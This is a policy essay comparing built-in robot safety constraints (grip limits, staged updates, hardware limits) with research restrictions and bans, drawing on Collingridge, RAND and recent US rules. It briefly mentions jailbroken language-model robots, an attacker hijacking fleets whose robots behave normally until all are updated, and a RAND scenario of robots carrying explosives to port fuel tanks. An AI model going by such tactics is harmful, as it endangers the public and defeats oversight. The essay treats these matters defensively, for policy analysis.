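Scientists observed the 1974 moratorium without moving their experiments elsewhere, so restrictions don't always displace research. The main reason seems to be that leading scientists in the field wanted the pause themselves and expected it to end soon. Restrictions that researchers consider unreasonable or permanent are much more likely to drive work abroad. This is an argument against a long national ban on robot learning, which would send ambitious companies to countries with fewer rules. The argument is weaker for a rule on how to run dangerous experiments,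 because most researchers already want to avoid hurting anyone.

Another problem is dual use, where the same knowledge can serve good and bad purposes. The topics planned for KAIST's centre included software that recognises and tracks objects. This software could help a weapon follow a target or help the lifting robot avoid trapping the daughter's hand. Banning the topic would have prevented both uses, while researchers could easily have evaded a ban on the purpose by describing the project differently.

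Dual use matters more when the research is closer to causing harm. An altered virus can cause a disaster as soon as it escapes, so a regulator who waits for a product is too late. A design for a stronger robot arm can't hurt many people until somebody builds a lot of arms, which gives an authority time to refuse a licence. Robot software falls between these cases. If a laboratory publishes a model that controls many existing robots, anyone who owns one can download it the same day.

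The best argument for early restrictions is that nobody can withdraw knowledge once others have it, whereas an authority can suspend a robot's licence. In early 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard and a few colleagues asked other scientists not to publish work on nuclear chain reactions, for fear that Germany would use it. The appeal failed when Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway, and others soon followed.

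But a ban can also prevent people from learning that a danger is smaller than they thought. If Berg's 1974 pause had become permanent, biologists would not have done the years of safe experiments that led NIH to relax its rules, and diabetics would not have had the human insulin that bacteria began producing a few years later. Research on robots can also reveal dangers. The researchers who jailbroke language-model robots may have taught a few attackers how to do the same, but they also warned makers not to rely on the model to behave safely.

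## Built-in constraints and research restrictions compared

A grip limit stops a robot's arms whenever they squeeze too hard. A ban on teaching robots to hold struggling people acts years earlier, on engineers who may never build a product. Both could prevent the same broken rib, but they differ in at least six ways:

| | Built-in constraint | Research restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Harms it can reach | Those that an engineer can describe and a machine can detect | Any harm that depends on knowledge nobody has yet |
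| When it acts | While the robot is in use | Before anyone can build the robot |
| How an authority checks it | By testing the machine | By inspecting laboratories, budgets and papers |
| How people evade it | They disable it, or use a robot without it | They move abroad, find private money or rename the project |
| Benefits lost | Some speed, strength or range of tasks | Every use of the knowledge, good or bad |
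| How easily it is undone | In minutes, but a technician can restore it | With one publication, and then for good |

Compliance with a built-in constraint is usually easier to check than compliance with a research restriction, because an inspector can test the robot directly, for example by loading its arm and cutting the power. A laboratory that has stopped an experiment looks much like one that is continuing it in secret. Few robotics experiments could be restricted by a limit as easy to check as Britain's 14-day limit on embryo research.

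### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, explained in 1980 why no moment is ideal for controlling a technology. While it is new, a government could change it easily but doesn't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his view that once the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow".

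Waiting for better forecasts doesn't help much. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a new technology is still changing, and that its effects become evident only as people deploy it widely and come to rely on it. For example, a manufacturer might learn that families tape over a lifting robot's load sensor only after selling 100,000 robots, when moving the sensor would mean sending a technician to every home.

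Research restrictions apply while a technology is still easy to control, which is also when people know least about it. Built-in constraints come later, when engineers have a robot to test but can still change its design.

Collingridge advised choosing technologies whose mistakes are cheap to correct. He called the cost of applying a remedy the control cost. Suppose a maker could add a mounting for a second brake to 100,000 robots for €20 each, a total of €2 million. If the first brake proved inadequate, the mounting would cut the cost of fitting another from €500 to €150 per robot, saving €35 million. The mounting is worth adding if the chance of needing it is above about 6%, and the maker does not have to predict how the first brake will fail.

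*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) identifies and questions the dilemma's assumptions about time, knowledge and power. Robots give a reason to doubt the assumption about time, because a robot's body can be old and widespread while its software is a day old. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, argues that robot bodies may spread slowly, since each needs money, safety certification and installation, but that updates could then improve the installed robots faster than institutions can adjust. Liu presents this as a possibility, because robots run by general-purpose models are still mostly in research, pilot projects or early sales.

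### RAND's pyramid, mandates and bans

The RAND paper *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) considers the most extreme version of this problem: what an attacker could do with millions of robots and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. In one scenario, robots and drones carry explosives to the oil and gas tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, while driverless vehicles keep emergency services away. The researchers give no probability for such an attack and acknowledge that experts disagree about when AGI might arrive.

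They arrange the defences in a pyramid with three layers:

1. **Safe design**, at the base. The robot works reliably around people, and goes somewhere safe if it breaks down.
2. **Security**, in the middle. Physical and digital protection keeps intruders from tampering with the robot or taking control of it.
3. **Law and regulation**, at the top. This layer includes liability, standards, rules on use and, for the greatest risks, bans.

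How strictly a robot needs to be regulated depends on what it can do and where it operates. A robot vacuum cleaner needs few rules in a home, but the researchers would ban it from the Oval Office.

They offer a list of possible policies. The main requirements are:

- limits on speed, range of motion and torque (turning force), including a weaker grip for some elder-care robots;
- a safe shutdown in which the robot's priorities are to avoid people, then to avoid critical infrastructure, and then to reach a place where it can wait for repair;
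- receivers that respond to keep-away signals, for example from an oil refinery;
- a secure channel for an authorised human controller, and a beacon that announces the robot's location and status;
- software updates only by cable, while the robot is at rest at an authorised charging station.

The possible bans would keep AGI out of robot controllers, which would use narrower AI instead, and stop AGI from building or downloading controllers without human authorisation and supervision. They would also prohibit wireless signals from unauthorised sources and weapons on civilian robots. These bans would apply to products and their uses, not to research.

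Some of the policies conflict. A robot that accepts signals only from its own controller can't respond to a refinery's keep-away signal. If the law makes an exception for such signals, a thief with a copied transmitter could drive security robots away from a warehouse. Updating by cable would stop an attacker from reprogramming a robot by radio, but someone who broke into the maker's systems could still send harmful software to every charging station.

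The ban on AGI in controllers would be especially hard to enforce because no agreed test separates AGI from a very good narrow system. Vermeer and colleagues also suggest a more practical principle from cybersecurity, which is to give a robot only the hardware and software its job requires. A model with 100 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), stored at one byte each, fills 100 gigabytes, so it won't fit on a robot with 16 gigabytes of memory. An inspector can check how much memory a robot has. But a memory limit fails if the robot takes instructions from a larger model over the internet, or if engineers later get the same ability out of a smaller one.

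Vermeer and colleagues have doubts about bans. People have to agree that a ban is necessary, which is difficult when the most dangerous robots are also the most useful. Malicious makers may ignore the ban, and legitimate ones may follow its wording while defeating its purpose. There may also be too many robots to inspect. The researchers conclude that most restrictions, and perhaps all, would have an economic cost.

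Another RAND study suggests that compulsory measures would also face political difficulty. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, asked 24 American experts to assess 11 kinds of measure over three rounds. The experts rated mandatory safety standards, mandatory audits and government restrictions on particular actors as least promising, and voluntary standards and incentives to find and disclose risks as most promising. Their views are weak evidence about a rule as simple as a robot's grip limit, because the study covered AI in general and they answered in early 2025, before the incidents and policy changes of 2026.

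### A care robot that could crush a patient

The lifting robot's arms may be able to squeeze hard enough to break a rib. A built-in constraint is well suited to this harm because an engineer can define the harm and a sensor can detect the force. Testing the force limit before the first sale is early enough, because the robot endangers nobody until it is near people, and an examiner can do the test then.

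A dishonest maker could leave out the force limit, but it would save little more than the price of some sensors and would risk losing its licence. The limit would also exclude some users. If each of the robot's two arms may push with no more than 400 newtons, together they can hold about 80 kilograms, so a man who weighs 100 kilograms could not use it. The maker could spread his weight over wider pads and apply for a higher limit. If someone disables the limit, an inspection can find the fault and a technician can repair it.

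A research restriction would do worse than built-in constraints on almost every criterion. It would not affect robot arms already on sale, and it could stop the work on touch sensors and gentle gripping that would make the next model safer.

*Beyond Tools and Persons* (2026) similarly concludes that product safety law is largely sufficient for robots confined to a bounded task, if compulsory audits of their algorithms are added. For companion robots it also recommends minimum standards for continuity of service, because a maker that switches one off for business reasons could harm an elderly person who depends on it, and a grip limit would not prevent that harm.

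It also wouldn't prevent harm that a robot causes gently, such as by pulling out a feeding tube. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson give the example of a robot that hands a knife to a toddler.

### A civilian robot with a weapon

A built-in constraint can do little to stop an owner who wants to cause harm, such as someone who bolts a gun to the back of a four-legged inspection robot. The maker could program the robot not to walk with an unapproved load, but a gun may weigh no more than a camera and a spare battery, and an owner willing to arm a robot is probably willing to replace its software.

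Restricting research would come too late because most of the knowledge is already public. Righetti and Boulanin (2026), in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, report that Ukrainian drone makers use Betaflight, a free flight-control program, in drones that explode on their targets. They think any motivated person or group could build a mobile weapon from open designs and ordinary commercial parts. Restricting research on walking or navigation now would hold back rescue robots, while the open designs would remain available.

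A ban on making and using armed robots works better. A bill in Massachusetts would forbid anyone to make, sell or operate a robot with a mounted weapon. When its sponsors filed the bill, the ACLU of Massachusetts, a civil liberties group, said it would also ban using robots to threaten, harass or physically restrain people. The legislature was still considering a version in July 2026, according to Mintz's *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics* (2026). A companion bill, the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act to ensure the responsible use of advanced robotic technologies* (2025), had reached the Senate's Ways and Means committee by the end of June.

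Such a ban is easy to check because a police officer can see a gun on a robot before it fires. The bill exempts the Department of Defense, its contractors and police who dispose of explosives, according to Scripps News' *Massachusetts lawmakers want to keep guns out of the hands of robots*, so the ban sacrifices few benefits. The ban on restraint needs more careful wording, because it might also apply to robotic arms that keep a confused patient from climbing out halfway through a lift, unless the final text distinguishes care from force.

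Boston Dynamics, which makes four-legged robots, supports the bill and already forbids customers to arm its general-purpose robots. A company can enforce its terms of use by refusing updates or suing, but only against its own customers, whereas a law also covers people who buy other brands. A law won't stop a determined attacker who builds an armed robot in secret, but it gives the police grounds to seize the robot if they find it before an attack.

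### A humanoid that one update could transform

In a hypothetical case, a company has sold a million humanoids that can fetch cups and fold laundry, then sends out an overnight update that lets them do almost any manual job a person can do. No such update exists, but robots with suitable bodies are starting to reach homes. *The Robot in Your Living Room Has No Rulebook* (Ingold, 2026) reports that Unitree sells a humanoid for $4,900 and that Figure AI began testing its third model in real homes in late 2025.

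A separate safety controller would still limit the robots' speed and force, provided the update couldn't change it. But many of the new dangers don't require high speed or force, such as a robot mixing the wrong cleaning products or letting a burglar in. Safety rules inside the model aren't reliable enough to prevent such harms. Researchers at King's College London and Carnegie Mellon University judged robots run by popular AI models unsafe for general-purpose use, according to The Robot Report's *Popular AI models aren't ready to safely run robots, say CMU researchers* (2025).

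A licence could require approval before the company sends out such an update. That would work if the company applied, but it would not stop an intruder from sending the update. National Law Review's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) describes an incident in which someone gained remote access to thousands of robots in American homes, reportedly as many as 7,000.

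The American import ban of July 2026 responds partly to this danger, but it mostly concerns future robots. The FCC (2026), the communications regulator, bars new foreign-made models unless they receive special approval. Owners can keep their robots, and shops can continue selling models the regulator had already authorised. Those models can also receive software updates that reduce harm to consumers until at least January 2029, according to Security Affairs' *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks*. Allowing these updates is sensible, since robots with unrepaired faults are easier to hijack. But the ban leaves in use robots that a harmful update could make dangerous. It also applies only to foreign-made robots, so companies can still sell an American-made humanoid with the same hands and computer.

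An authority could act earlier by requiring the company to leave out hardware that a laundry robot doesn't need, such as a computer powerful enough to run a very large model. This is probably the best constraint for this case, but it would also rule out later improvements that customers want, such as learning to cook for someone who can't cook for herself.

Even that measure may fail if a laboratory publishes a model that can run on most existing humanoids. Some owners would remove any safeguards in it, and no company would be issuing an update that an authority could refuse. Only a limit on developing or releasing the model could have prevented this.

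This argument for a research restriction holds only if robot bodies are already widespread, the possible harm is severe, and the model is hard for others to reproduce. Officials would also have to decide before they had seen what the model could do. They could make a mistake less harmful by restricting only the model's release, so that the laboratory could go on studying it with its own robots.

### Permits, staged approval and controlled access

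A complete ban can prevent the research needed to make a constraint work. Testing whether a robot can detect a gun on its back, for example, requires putting one there. The Massachusetts bill lets the attorney general approve private tests of anti-weaponisation technology case by case. For now, the American import ban also exempts robots imported purely for research and development, according to Digital Trends' *The US is trying to kick foreign robots out*.

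Field-trial permits and staged approval reduce the Collingridge dilemma by letting an authority learn while there are still few robots to correct. Suppose a faulty update makes one humanoid in 10,000 do something dangerous each day. If the company updates its whole fleet of a million robots at once, it can expect 100 incidents on the first day. If it starts with 10,000, it can expect about one a day, with a 95% chance of at least one within three days. The company can then withdraw the update before the other 990,000 robots receive it. Staging works much less well against an attacker, who could program the robots to behave normally until the whole fleet had the update.

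Laboratories can also release their work in stages. Righetti and Boulanin observe that robotics, unlike nuclear science and biology, has no specific rules on dangerous research, but they think closing research indiscriminately would do great damage. They suggest ranking projects by risk, much as biologists rank laboratories by biosafety level. A drone's flight software would rank as riskier than an open-source surgical robot because it is easier to misuse directly and can cause harm on a larger scale. People seeking access to the riskiest code would have to prove their identity and state their purpose, as is already common for customers ordering synthetic genes.

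Controlled access would let a hospital's engineers use a gripping program that a stranger couldn't download. Its main weakness is that a single approved user could copy and publish the program. A voluntary scheme also wouldn't bind laboratories that didn't join.

Research into built-in constraints deserves public money whatever a government decides about bans. Alt and colleagues want new methods for predicting and controlling the effects of a robot's actions, which a robot would need to keep a knife away from a toddler. Even this work has some dual-use risk, because software that predicts which actions would hurt a child could also help someone choose those actions.

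### Do constraints make research bans unnecessary?

Supporters of relying on constraints argue that knowledge doesn't hurt anyone until somebody puts it into a machine, so scientists can study whatever they like if every machine has a working constraint. Critics usually reply that constraints protect people only from makers who comply. Vermeer and colleagues concede this in a footnote, saying that safe design applies mainly to responsible actors.

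How much this reply matters depends on whether the harm is an accident or an attack. Suppose a country has a million lifting robots, and each year one in 100 robots without a proper brake injures someone, compared with one in 10,000 with the brake. If no robot has the brake, 10,000 people are injured each year. If 99% have it, about 200 are. Nearly complete compliance therefore prevents nearly all the accidents, and a ban on research into lifting would prevent few more while delaying the technology.

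If 1% of a million humanoid robots lack protection against hijacking, 10,000 remain vulnerable, and an attacker may need only a few. Makers who don't comply therefore matter far more than their market share suggests, and constraints in other makers' robots offer little protection against such an attack.

People who ignore a rule requiring built-in constraints can also ignore a research ban. The ban stops them only if they depend on laboratories that obey it. Someone who wants to arm a robot dog doesn't need a laboratory, because the parts are sold in shops and the software is free. A group that wants a model that can operate any humanoid robot may have to wait until a large company builds one and then publishes it or loses control of it. Restricting that company's work could keep the model from the group for years, unless a laboratory in another country builds it first.
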